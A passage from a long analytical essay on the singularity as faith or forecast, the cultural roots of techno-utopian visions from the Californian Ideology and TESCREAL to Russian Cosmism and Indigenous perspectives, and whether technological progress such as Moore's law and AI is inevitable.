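5. People who believe in the singularity are therefore fideists, who rely on faith instead of reasons, whether or not the singularity happens.

The third step requires too much, because a premise can be uncertain and still support a reasonable degree of belief. Suppose there is an 80% chance that human-level AI will arrive, an 80% chance that it would then lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and an 80% chance that this would lead to vastly superhuman AI. The chance of the conclusion is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. With 50% at each step, it is 12.5%. Both results are lower than the chance of any single step, so the rule about the weakest step is too generous to the believers. But someone who gives the singularity a 12.5% chance on these grounds is not relying on faith.

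Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion objected to the word "fideist" because Bringsjord says there are arguments for the singularity and sets out to debunk them. People who offer arguments are not fideists, even if the arguments are bad. Michael Anissimov, a writer on the singularity, replied in the same collection that there is no good evidence that brains can compute anything an ordinary computer cannot.

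Vinge's reply was more relaxed. He thought that strict proof was of little use outside mathematics, and that people who plan for the future have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He didn't mind if some of them had a little faith, because entrepreneurs without any would fail less often but also invent less.

The claim about empirical evidence has held up worst. Bringsjord and his co-authors proposed a milestone for machines: writing a program from a mathematical description of a simple function. AI systems now do this routinely and complete much larger software projects. That falls well short of a singularity, but believers in the first premise have much better evidence than they had in 2012.

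One way to separate faith from forecasting is to ask what would count against each claim.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| People will have the means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023 (Vinge) | Its absence in 2023 |
| AI will match people at everything by 2029 (Kurzweil) | A task in 2029 that people still do better |
| Human-level AI will arrive within centuries (Chalmers) | Several centuries without it |
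| A singularity will happen eventually | No delay, however long |
| A copy of a person's mind is that same person | No known observation |
| The universe exists in order to become intelligent | No known observation |

Vinge risked being proved wrong by giving dates. His thirty-year forecast expired in 2023 without any machine that surpassed people in every area, although his outer limit of 2030 has not yet passed. Kurzweil has kept his date of 2029 for decades. Both are much easier to refute than a believer who replaces each failed date with a later one.

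An experiment could not easily settle whether a person would survive being copied into a computer. If engineers copied a dying woman's mind, the copy would remember her childhood and insist that it was her, whether she had survived or had died and left a convincing replica. The promise of immortality therefore rests partly on a philosophical assumption that better computers can't confirm. This doesn't make the assumption religious, since philosophers have argued about personal identity for centuries without appealing to God.

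Many writers on the singularity offer no salvation. In a passage quoted in Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.*, Vinge predicted that the human era would end shortly after superhuman intelligence arrived. Eden and colleagues call the possible consequences "conceivably dire". Ancient apocalypses also contain catastrophe, but God saves the faithful from it. If a superintelligent machine killed everyone, faith would make no difference. Bostrom's view is closer to the ancient apocalypses because he thinks humanity could face either extinction or an immensely good future, but everyone would share the same outcome, with no division between the saved and the damned.

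Sceptics can be just as confident without good evidence. In 2018 Raw Story's *The right-wing politics of the 'Singularity'* stated that belief in even mildly human-like AI "requires considerable delusion". Four years later ChatGPT was holding conversations with millions of people. The science writer Michael Shermer (2012), in *In the Year 9595*, joked that the singularity is ten years away "and always will be". Taken literally, this claim is hard to refute, like the belief that the singularity must happen eventually. Every year without a singularity seems to confirm it, and only the singularity itself could refute it.

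## Where the visions come from and what other traditions imagine

If fear of death and grief for the dead were enough to produce the techno-utopian vision, most cultures should have imagined something like it. Many critics think the vision is much more local, the product of a small group of well-paid engineers and investors on the American West Coast who assumed their own hopes described humanity's future. e-flux's *Abnormal Encephalization in the Age of Machine Learning* treats belief in the Singularity as a trait of the "twenty-first century Californian adult" that anthropologists might study.

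### The Californian Ideology

The British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron (1995), in *The Californian Ideology*, tried to explain an odd alliance. In 1969 Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, sent armed police against hippies who had occupied a park in Berkeley. By 1995 former hippies and conservative Republicans were predicting the same digital future in the pages of *Wired* magazine. The explanation runs roughly as follows:

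1. The hippies' heirs hoped that electronic media would let everyone speak freely, beyond the control of big business and government.
2. Conservatives hoped that the same media would free entrepreneurs from regulation.
3. These hopes conflict, because a network where people share information for nothing is not a market. But if technology brings freedom by itself, nobody has to choose between them.
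4. The combination appealed to skilled programmers, engineers and media workers, who were well paid and independent but had no guarantee of continued work.
5. The ideology therefore reflects the history of the West Coast and the position of one class, although its supporters present it as everyone's future.

Barbrook and Cameron's best evidence in the essay is that the American government paid for almost all of the internet's first twenty years, and that IBM built its first programmable digital computer at the request of the Defense Department. So the free market that *Wired* celebrated had not produced these technologies alone.

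Louis Rossetto, who founded *Wired*, replied that they did not understand how technology spreads. According to *Afterlives of the Californian Ideology* (Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider, 2023), he argued that new products become cheap for everyone only because wealthy people buy them early at high prices. The history of the chip supports both sides. The average price of an integrated circuit fell from about $50 in 1962 to $2.33 in 1968, as Rossetto would expect. But the early customer was the American government, which bought the entire output in 1962, mainly for missiles and spacecraft.

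Barbrook and Cameron also connected the ideology with slavery. Thomas Jefferson, a hero to many digital libertarians, owned hundreds of slaves and used a dumb waiter at his estate to limit his contact with them. They saw a similar wish in the search for AI, for a strong and loyal slave who will never rebel. They thought nobody could fulfil this wish, because people will always have to invent, build and maintain the machines. They gave no argument for "always", and the claim is harder to defend now that AI systems do some of the inventing.

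Their example of another path was Minitel, a French online service. The state telephone company gave away the terminals, and once enough people had them, private firms and community groups supplied the content. Minitel had about 25 million users in the 1990s but lost them to the World Wide Web and closed in 2012. It shows that a digital network can develop under a different policy, though not that the policy works better in the long run. The Web was not solely California's achievement, since it came from CERN, a publicly funded physics laboratory near Geneva.

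The essay relies mostly on books and magazines, which show what *Wired* printed but not how many engineers believed it. Barbrook seems comfortable with this, since his later interview with Schneider (2023) is titled *Polemic Becomes Canon*.

### How the counterculture met the computer

In his archival history *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006), Fred Turner examines how people's view of computers changed. In 1964, students at Berkeley hung punched computer cards around their necks to protest that the authorities were treating them as data. Thirty years later, many people saw computers as tools of personal freedom. Smaller machines explain part of the change, but Turner points out that a desktop computer can also tie an employee more closely to the company.

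Turner's explanation begins in the laboratories of the Second World War and the Cold War. He found that scientists, soldiers and engineers there collaborated across disciplines and started projects much as entrepreneurs do, despite the laboratories' popular image as rigid and bureaucratic. They shared the language of cybernetics, which describes machines, living things and societies as systems that process information.

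Meanwhile, some young radicals in the counterculture organised political parties and marched against the Vietnam War. Others, whom Turner calls the New Communalists, gave up on politics and hoped to change society through technology and altered consciousness. Tens of thousands of them set out to found communes between 1967 and 1970. The writer Stewart Brand started the *Whole Earth Catalog* for them in 1968, and it offered deerskin jackets alongside Hewlett-Packard calculators and books on cybernetics. Members of Brand's circle later met on the WELL, an early online community founded in 1985, and helped to create *Wired* in 1993.

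If Turner is right, the New Communalists admired Cold War research from the start, so business did not corrupt a movement that had opposed technology. His account also answers Jeffrey Kaplan, a veteran of the counterculture, who objected to Barbrook and Cameron that technological utopianism was hardly a defining feature of the movement. Turner attributes it to only one wing. He documents who met whom and who published whom, which is much better evidence than a resemblance between ideas. But a historian who follows one network will tend to see its influence everywhere, and Good and Vinge did not need Brand's circle to think of an intelligence explosion.

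Patrick McCray (2012), in *California Dreamin’*, studies people with bolder plans than the readers of the *Catalog*. He calls them "visioneers" because they combined a vision of a transformed society with detailed engineering. Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton, asked his students in 1969 whether a planet's surface is the right place for an expanding technological civilisation. He concluded that it is not, designed self-contained settlements in open space, and estimated that the first would cost about $30 billion, not much more than the $25 billion NASA had spent on Apollo.

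His research assistant Eric Drexler turned from space to molecular machines. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) proposed machines that could build almost anything atom by atom. People who wanted to be frozen after death were among the first to welcome the idea, because such machines might one day repair their frozen cells.

Distillations' *A Future without Limits*, a review of McCray's book on the visioneers, describes them as reacting against *The Limits to Growth*. O'Neill saw space colonies as a way to avoid the nearly totalitarian controls he thought a world of limits would need.

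Space settlement, molecular machines and the defeat of death often appear in the same books. Geraci traced such combinations to apocalyptic religion. McCray's research suggests another reason, which is that supporters of these projects read the same newsletters, attended the same conferences and asked the same software millionaires for money.

McCray's evidence from archives, interviews and membership records also bears on whether the vision belongs to one place and class. By 1980 American groups that promoted space settlement had about 40,000 members. Roughly a third of the groups were in California, which had about a tenth of the country's population, but most were elsewhere. O'Neill taught in New Jersey, his best-known supporters' club began in Arizona, and Drexler and Kurzweil both studied in Massachusetts. McCray rejects any strong claim that California was exceptional. He thinks the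 state attracted visioneers because it had aerospace and computer firms, open-minded research centres, rich donors and a libertarian political culture.

The evidence about class is stronger. In the L5 Society, the club that began in Arizona, about 70% of members had college degrees, compared with about 17% of American adults at the time. More than two-thirds of members were under 35, and most were single men.

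### The TESCREAL thesis

The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have made a more serious accusation. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres group seven movements under one acronym:

- **T**ranshumanism: people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds.
- **E**xtropianism: an early Californian form of transhumanism, which also looked forward to settling space and creating new kinds of minds.
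- **S**ingularitarianism: people will soon create superhuman intelligence.
- **C**osmism: a recent movement with similar aims, which borrowed its name from the older Russian one.
- **R**ationalism: the community that Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning.
- **E**ffective **a**ltruism: people should use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.
- **L**ongtermism: the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

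They claim that these movements share a lineage going back to eugenics, and that this lineage explains why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

The leaders, at least, do share a lineage. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both wrote on the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and his essay on astronomical waste later became a founding text of longtermism.

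In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts that the groups share premises but denies that they share an ideology. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone. Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays AI will be to blame for the deaths of sick and hungry people. They can argue about this only because both believe that machines could match human minds and that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who agree on elections and free speech but on little else. Someone who donates to malaria charities or worries about dangerous AI doesn't necessarily want to become posthuman.

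Gebru and Torres have a partial defence. Globaia, a non-profit that published a guide to their paper, notes that not everyone associated with these movements holds all of the views, and that the thesis is about the ideologies behind the race to AGI. That is reasonable, but it means that nobody can infer from Bostrom's writing what a particular effective altruist believes.

Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", believed in eugenics both before and after he wrote his 1957 essay of that title. "Transhumanism" proposed that humanity could transcend itself as a whole. Huxley had been vice-president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1937 to 1944, and was its president from 1959 to 1962. In 1962 he told a symposium that civilisation was "becoming dysgenic", meaning that the population's heredity was getting worse.

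The essay itself is weaker evidence. It is mostly about giving people better education and surroundings, though it also calls for "quality of people, not mere quantity". Huxley had attacked Nazi theories of race in a 1935 book. The organised transhumanist movement began only in the late 1980s, about thirty years after the essay, so he can hardly have founded it.

Later writings matter more than Huxley's. In 2002 Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures" among possible threats to humanity's future, although he thought they would act too slowly to matter. In 2023 he apologised for a racist email he had sent to the Extropians' list in the 1990s. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of the paper, distinguishes a first wave of eugenics, in which governments controlled who could have children, from a second, in which parents would choose their children's genes. California alone sterilised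 more than 20,000 people during the first wave.

Defenders reply that the first wave was evil because it was coercive. Critics answer that people who choose freely can still rank some lives as worth less than others. If nearly all parents rejected embryos with a certain disability, people with that disability might get less support and face more contempt, even though no parent had been forced. This is a serious argument, but it is about ethics and does not depend on anything Huxley said or did.

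Torres argued in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that these ideologies are a central reason why OpenAI and Google DeepMind are trying to create AGI. There is good evidence for this claim as it applies to the companies' founding. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. A foundation with close ties to effective altruism also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

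But money on that scale could not pay for today's data centres. Chip makers, cloud companies and ordinary shareholders have invested far more, and the hope of profit is enough to explain why. The ideology probably helps to explain why a few people began to pursue AGI when most researchers thought it absurd, but it explains much less about why the pursuit continues.

Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems for defined tasks, because nobody can develop proper safety tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything. Someone who rejects every historical claim about eugenics could still accept this engineering argument.

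### Whose future it is

Other critics ask which people the visions include. In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study how people imagine AI, observed that films, stock photographs and the makers of humanoid robots nearly always depict it as white. The common use of white plastic in household goods doesn't explain the machines' European faces or their accents. In a 2018 experiment by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, most participants assigned a race to a robot with a white or brown surface, although they could have answered that it had none.

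Cave and Dihal offer several explanations. Designers may treat white people as the default, or may associate intelligence and authority with whiteness. White machines also allow a fantasy in which a comfortable class has perfect servants and no longer needs the people of colour who now do that work. Their argument challenges betterment, particularly the assumption that abundance will mean abundance for everyone. Because it concerns what people imagine, it cannot show who will actually benefit. However, designers who picture only some people as the users of a technology may well build it for them.

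Syed Mustafa Ali, who studies computing and colonial history at Britain's Open University, goes further in *Transhumanism and/as Whiteness* (2017), arguing that transhumanism responds to a crisis of white dominance. European colonizers ranked themselves as fully human and the peoples they ruled as less so. Ali argues that as this ranking lost authority, a new one appeared that placed posthumans above ordinary people.

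This challenges the assumption of direction, because a belief that history moves upward also ranks some people as supposedly behind. Ali's claim about motives is much harder to test. Transhumanists could want longer lives simply because they don't want to die, and his theory doesn't specify what they would say or do differently if he were wrong. But his warning about rankings doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If only the rich could afford enhancement, the enhanced might treat other people as earlier elites treated those they considered inferior.

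*Whose Safety?* (2026) applies a similar criticism to AI safety, drawing on the Jamaican philosopher Sylvia Wynter. She argued that Europeans took one kind of person, whom she called "Man", to represent all human beings. A utopia designed for Man leaves out Black and marginalised people even when it promises to liberate everyone. More practically, the paper argues that the rules for when AI companies must act leave out the harms of anti-Black racism. Readers can check this in the companies' policies. Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research, for example, depends on the pace of progress, regardless of who suffers from it.

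Studies of how executives write have found a similar habit of generalising. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines two essays that present AGI as the next historical age, although it results from decisions by particular firms and investors. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) finds a belief among AI executives that technology is both the main cause of social change and the best way to solve problems, which makes politics look like an obstacle. Both studies are about rhetoric, and the executives' forecasts may be correct even if their writing is self-serving.

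### The dead and the stars in Russia

If the vision came only from Californian or capitalist conditions, it should be absent where those conditions were absent. It was not absent in Russia. Fedorov, the Christian thinker who hoped to raise the dead, was a Moscow librarian who died in 1903. His writings, which friends published after his death as *The Philosophy of the Common Task*, contain an argument along these lines:

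1. All people owe their lives to their parents, who owed theirs to earlier generations.
2. Death comes from blind forces of nature, which people can learn to control.
3. A generation that enjoys what its ancestors built, and leaves them dead, profits from their loss.
4. The living therefore have a duty to bring back everyone who has ever died, and should unite all science and labour for this purpose.
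5. The Earth could not hold them all, so people must settle other worlds.

The fifth step makes sense if one accepts the others. By a common estimate, about 117 billion people have been born, fourteen times as many as are alive today. The second step is the weakest, because controlling the causes of death would not recover what decay has destroyed. Fedorov hoped that scientists could trace and reassemble the scattered particles of each body, but the same atoms have belonged to many bodies and carry no trace of which ones.

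Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a provincial schoolteacher who had read in Fedorov's library as a teenager, worked out how to leave the Earth. He published the basic equation of rocket flight in 1903:

change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass).

A rocket needs about 9.4 kilometres per second of velocity to reach orbit, including what it loses to gravity and air resistance. Good hydrogen engines have an exhaust speed of 4.4 kilometres per second, so the starting mass must be e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5, times the final mass, and nearly nine-tenths of the rocket is fuel. Tsiolkovsky proposed building rockets in stages to get around this problem, and imagined settlements in orbit with greenhouses and artificial gravity. He was a visioneer half a century before O'Neill. McCray begins his essay on California with Tsiolkovsky's remark that fantasy comes first and calculation follows.

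These ideas outlived the Russian Empire. In the early 1920s a group called the Biocosmists demanded immortality and freedom of movement in space as basic human rights, and argued that the revolution would be incomplete without them. They wanted both for everyone, under common ownership. Cosmism therefore shows that the promise of endless life in space is not only Western or capitalist. The Cosmist version also appeared in print before Bernal's.

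Cosmism cannot show that the vision arises without Christianity, because Fedorov was a devout Orthodox Christian who saw his project as carrying out God's will. Historians applied the label "Russian cosmism" only in the 1970s, to thinkers who had often disagreed with each other, so Brennan's objection to the TESCREAL bundle applies to this grouping too.

Cosmism also complicates the claim that the vision's roots lie in Anglo-American eugenics. Tsiolkovsky wanted to breed better human beings and painlessly end the lives of creatures that mostly suffer. He was far from the Eugenics Society in London but reached similar conclusions from a similar wish to perfect life.

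Fedorov differs from Kurzweil most in his idea of time. He despised the ordinary belief in progress because it encourages each generation to feel superior to the dead, and he thought the whole purpose of the future was to repair the past by resurrecting them. Kurzweil hopes to use AI to recreate his father, who died in 1970, from his letters and other records, but this is a private wish rather than the aim of his theory about the future.

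### One technology or many

China provides a test case with less Christian influence. The reformer Kang Youwei spent decades on his *Book of Great Unity*, which appeared in full in 1935, after his death. He started from a Confucian teaching that history passes from disorder through approaching peace to great peace. He predicted a world without nations or private property, in which machines would do the hard work and medicine would greatly extend life. Like some Western utopians, he had repugnant ideas about race, and expected darker-skinned people to disappear through intermarriage. Kang had read widely about the West, so his case is not fully independent. But he found the idea that history improves in a Chinese classic, and did not need to take it from Augustine.

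Other Chinese texts reject the promise of labour-saving machines. In the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic more than two thousand years old, a disciple of Confucius meets a gardener carrying water to his plants in a jar. He tells the gardener about a device that could water a hundred plots in a day. The gardener says he already knows about it but would be ashamed to use it, because people who rely on clever machines develop scheming hearts.

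The Hong Kong philosopher Yuk Hui built a theory on such differences. In *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016), he argued that all peoples make tools, but each does so within its own understanding of the cosmos and of how to live. He calls this combination "cosmotechnics". In the Chinese tradition, he writes, a tool should serve the Dao, the way things properly go, whereas modern technology treats nature as a stock of resources. Hui objects to the singularity because it places every society on one timeline to the same destination, leaving only the question of who gets there first.

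Hui claims that people could choose other purposes and therefore build other systems. He can accept that a chip works the same way in Shenzhen as in San Jose, because he doesn't claim that physics varies. His argument would be more convincing with a modern, large-scale example. Chinese medicine, one of his examples, rests on a different picture of the body, but patients of any culture still want to know whether a treatment works.

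China today is also a poor example of resistance to techno-utopian hopes. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. A loose group of Chinese internet writers known as the Industrial Party argues that engineering matters more to a nation's fate than political values. In a chapter of *Imagining AI* (2023), edited by Cave and Dihal, Bing Song suggests that Chinese philosophers have worried less about superhuman machines because their traditions don't set human beings above the rest of nature. If she is right, this view of humanity can make people more willing to build such machines.

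### Machines as neighbours and relatives

When Bartneck and colleagues compared attitudes toward robots in several countries in the 2000s, Americans were the least negative, and the Japanese were not especially positive. Yet Western journalists often report that the Japanese love robots, and attribute this to the Shinto belief that objects can have spirits. Some evidence supports this view. The robot boy in Osamu Tezuka's comic *Astro Boy* (1952) is a hero, and a Buddhist temple near Tokyo has held funerals for hundreds of robot dogs.

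Part of the image comes from deliberate promotion. In 2007 the Japanese government published a plan that described the daily life of a fictional family in 2025, including their household robot. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson argued that such plans use futuristic machines to preserve a traditional household, with robots caring for the old so that Japan doesn't have to admit more immigrants. By the end of 2025, hardly any Japanese families had a robot that did more than clean the floor. In another chapter of *Imagining AI*, Hirofumi Katsuno and Daniel White describe engineers who try to give robots *kokoro*, or heart, and who present this as distinctively Japanese. Their robots succeed by being good company and don't need to surpass people.

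Indigenous writers have questioned the relation between people and machines more deeply. The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020) came out of two workshops in Hawaii, where participants from North America, the Pacific, Australia and New Zealand discussed how to design AI from Indigenous starting points. Jason Edward Lewis, who edited it, had already proposed with three co-authors that people might treat machines as kin, with duties on both sides, instead of as tools or slaves. Barbrook and Cameron saw the dream of AI as a dream of slavery, and this proposal would change what people want from AI as well as how they design it.

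The paper presents several views rather than a single programme, and its contributors insist that there is no one Indigenous perspective. Under its guidelines, designers should begin with a particular community, respect that community's control over its data, and consider the whole chain of production, including the mines that supply the metals. One workshop group built a prototype that recognises objects in photographs and names them in Hawaiian. It has a defined task, as Gebru and Torres recommend, and its success depends on whether people speak more Hawaiian.

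These ideas conflict with the premise that nature is raw material. Someone who regards rivers and stones as relatives would see Kurzweil's computer-filled universe as vast destruction. Someone who believes a person consists partly of ties to a family and a place would also doubt that a mind copied into a machine could be the same person. Kinship is a vague guide to engineering, since people disagree about what they owe their relatives and would probably disagree more about what they owe computers, but "benefiting humanity" is just as vague.

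Afrofuturism, which imagines the future through the history and art of Africa and its diaspora, is closer to the techno-utopians in its enthusiasm for space. In the film *Space Is the Place* (1974), the jazz musician Sun Ra plans to settle Black Americans on another planet. In Octavia Butler's novel *Parable of the Sower* (1993), followers of a fictional religion believe that humanity's destiny is to live among the stars. But the heroine, who has fled a burning town in a collapsing California, values this goal mainly because people who share a difficult goal may stop destroying one another.

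Techno-utopians who write about the singularity treat catastrophe as a future risk on the way to paradise, while many Afrofuturists place it in the past. The critic Kodwo Eshun and others have argued that, for the descendants of enslaved Africans, strangers with superior technology have already arrived, abducted millions of people and destroyed their world. Similarly, the Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte has written that many Indigenous people already live in what their ancestors would have considered a dystopia. Better technology made both disasters possible, so people who remember them have good reason to ask who will control new technology before they welcome it.

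These examples come mostly from philosophers, artists and activists, who may be no more typical of their societies than Kurzweil is of his. But they still show that three ideas in the techno-utopian vision are not universal: that history advances towards a single high point, that a self is a pattern that can be copied, and that nature exists for people to master. People can accept that computers will keep improving without holding any of these ideas, but Kurzweil's claim that the Singularity is humanity's destiny depends on them.

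## The belief that the future cannot be stopped

Kurzweil calls the Singularity humanity's destiny, and Sam Altman wrote in 2021 that the coming technological revolution was "unstoppable". Both express technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. If they are right, debating whether a technology is good won't affect whether people get it.

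### Three grounds for inevitability

Some determinists appeal to a law of nature. Kurzweil thinks that technology continues an acceleration that began with life and that no government could interrupt for long. Popper's objection to historical laws applies here, since a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, and those conditions include people's decisions.

Other determinists point out that several people can invent the same thing independently. In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce later invented the integrated circuit separately, within a few months of each other. Such cases show that an invention rarely depends on one person, but they don't show that anyone will pay to develop it. A list of inventions also leaves out what people could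 have invented but didn't. The argument is weaker for a technology that requires billions of dollars than for one that requires only a workshop.

The third ground is competition. According to Fisher and Severini, Vinge declared the singularity inevitable in 1983 while dismissing the question of how it would come about as unimportant. Vinge's 1993 essay added an argument:

1. Every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage.
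2. The advantage is so great that some company or government will always want it.
3. Laws and customs restrain only those who obey them.
4. A ban therefore just ensures that someone else gets the technology first.
5. So if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government is terrified of it.

Vinge thought competition would defeat safety rules too, because any rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable, and developers would prefer the more dangerous version. But he allowed that superhuman machines might prove impossible, in which case hardware would stop improving and people would enjoy a golden age without further progress. He also thought people could influence how the Singularity began, just as a small nudge can determine where an avalanche starts.

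The fourth step depends on how much anyone gains by going ahead alone. Suppose two companies each choose whether to race or hold back. Each number measures how well a company does, counting both profit and danger.

| What they do | If a lead is worth a lot | If a lead is worth little |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |
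| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

If a lead is worth a lot, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 1 instead of 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation Vinge describes. If a lead is worth little, a company should race only when it expects the other to, so the outcome depends on what they believe about each other.

If a government could detect racing and impose a penalty of 2, each company in the prisoner's dilemma would do better to hold back, whatever the other did. Vinge's argument therefore also requires that nobody can enforce a ban on all the relevant competitors. That is plausible for rival countries, which have no government above them, but much less so for companies within one country.

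### How Moore's law became a target

Moore's law is the determinists' favourite example of a technology with its own momentum, but historians of the industry mostly describe it as a forecast that firms worked hard to make true. Moore came to agree, recalling in van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* that the law became something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

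This took time. Moore told Mollick (2006) that he doubted anyone had planned a business around his 1975 forecast. The early trend was also less regular than it looked. Moore had plotted only chips close to the limit of what factories could make, and he left a gap from 1965 to 1968 because no product came near that limit. His business partner Robert Noyce republished the graph for a wider audience in 1977 without explaining the selection, so readers saw almost twenty years of unbroken growth.

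Mollick argues that competition from Japan then fixed the pace. The decisive product was the 64K memory chip, which stored about 64,000 bits. From 1976 to 1979, five Japanese electronics firms carried out joint research on chips, and their government paid 40% of the cost. Most American firms tried to use their 64K chips to introduce techniques they would need for the next generation, and ran into delays. In earlier years, the whole industry would have released the chip late. But the Japanese firms upgraded their existing designs and reached the market almost two years ahead.

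Memory chips get cheaper to make as production grows, so latecomers had higher costs just as prices were falling. By 1983 Japanese firms had three-quarters of the world market for the main type of memory chip. A firm could lose its customers by falling behind the expected pace or by trying to get ahead of it.

No firm could keep up the pace of Moore's law alone, because chip makers bought their materials and machines from other companies. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) describes how Moore and his associates at Intel promoted the law throughout the industry and set up national, then international, roadmaps. The industry published these roadmaps from the early 1990s until 2016. They listed what chips would require many years ahead, such as the width of the finest lines, and marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet.

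A company that made lithography machines could start designing one years before anyone ordered it, because it expected chip makers to need it by the date in the roadmap. Chip makers planned products for that date because they expected the machines to be ready and their rivals to buy them. If most of these companies had expected slower progress, it would have made sense for each of them to plan for it.

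Harro van Lente and Arie Rip used Moore's law in 1998 as an example of a "prospective structure", a shared picture of the future that people fill in by acting on it. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, had already argued that promises turn into requirements. Once engineers have said that a chip could hold twice as many transistors in two years, managers budget for it, and a team that misses the date has failed. This work is part of the sociology of expectations, which *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* describes as the study of how people informally produce and circulate expectations about science and technology. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, observe that early expectations are often deterministic and play down the organisations and cultures on which a technology's future may depend.

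In *The Long Arm of Moore's Law* (2016), the historian Cyrus Mody also calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy and emphasises how much capital and how many people and institutions it required. He links the industry's needs to wider changes in American science, including the decline of basic research in companies and pressure on universities to produce commercial results.

An article in Physics World argues the opposite, that the basic physics of transistors made Moore's law foreseeable. The physicist Richard Feynman pointed out in 1959 that the known laws of physics left plenty of room to make devices smaller. Physics is an important part of the explanation, because no roadmap could have worked if smaller transistors had been impossible or useless. But it did not set the pace of the trend, since the physics was the same for the firms that were late with the 64K chip as for those that were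 early.

### Belief in inevitable AI

Fisher and Severini make a similar argument about AI. They call people who expect it to transform society "transformationalists" and those who doubt this "skeptics", and divide each camp into strong and weak forms.

| Camp | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | The transformation is certain (Vinge, Kurzweil, Altman) | It is likely, if present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible (Bostrom) |
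| Sceptics | Nobody can usefully predict technology so far ahead (the philosopher Margaret Boden) | Long-range forecasts are possible, but the transformationalists use the wrong curves (Modis) |

They think the camps disagree on three questions that technical expertise cannot settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether people could recognise it, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether innovation will outpace the obstacles to it.

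Evidence bears on these questions more than Fisher and Severini allow. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that AI trained on human behaviour will not outperform humans, but AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Whether AI transforms society depends mainly on what it can do, so these proofs are relevant even though they don't show that a machine understands anything. Measurements of research productivity and AI capabilities also bear on the third question, although they cannot show how long a trend will last.

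Forecasts of superhuman AI may shape the expert opinion that is later cited to support them. In his 2014 book, Bostrom relied on surveys of experts rather than on the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil. But about 68% of the respondents came from conferences organized by the researchers who ran the surveys, and one survey had a response rate of only 31%. People who already took superhuman AI seriously were probably more likely to attend and to answer, so the surveys may partly have measured the influence of earlier forecasts.

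Their main conclusion is that if human-level AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believe it is. The history of the atomic bomb partly supports this. The United States and Britain hurried to build the bomb because they feared Germany would build one first. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was far from having one, but the project continued, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for that reason.

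But a company that stops believing in inevitability still has a reason to race if a lead is worth a lot. Fisher and Severini's conclusion is strongest if companies overestimate what a lead is worth, or would hold back if they trusted their rivals to do the same. Nobody knows how far either condition holds for AI.

O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that the companies building superhuman AI gain when people accept that it is coming. When executives say that nobody can stop progress, he writes, they mean "you can't stop us". The belief helps the companies raise money and makes them seem the only ones able to manage the danger, while governments put off regulation for fear of handicapping their own firms. Investors keep the profits if the technology succeeds, but the public bears much of the cost of the data centres if it disappoints.

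O'Sullivan thinks the prediction is partly self-fulfilling, because money and researchers move towards general AI, leaving other approaches short of both. He also notes that forecasters have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-twentieth century. Such a date is near enough to justify investment now but too far off for anyone to be held accountable for it.

The companies' interest in the claim is a good reason to check it but doesn't make it false. Funding an attempt doesn't guarantee its success. In the early 1970s the American government expected the country to have about 1,000 nuclear reactors by 2000, but it had just over 100.

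### Technologies that people slowed or dropped

In the 1960s, Britain and France, the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build supersonic airliners. President Kennedy announced the American project in 1963, just after Pan American had reserved several of the British and French Concordes. Congress stopped funding the American aircraft in 1971 because of its cost and fears about noise and pollution. Rivals did not take the market that the United States gave up, as they should have if Vinge's argument applied to every technology. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, the Soviet aircraft carried passengers for just seven months, and Boeing did very well selling slower airliners.

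Some countries have rejected nuclear power even after paying for it. Austria built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, but 50.5% of voters rejected it in a 1978 referendum, and it never opened. Italy shut its reactors after a referendum in 1987, and Germany closed its last three in 2023. Other countries carried on, and China has built more than fifty reactors. This supports the view that one country's refusal doesn't end a technology. But refusal isn't necessarily pointless, since Austrians got the outcome they voted for and no rival gained a decisive advantage over them.

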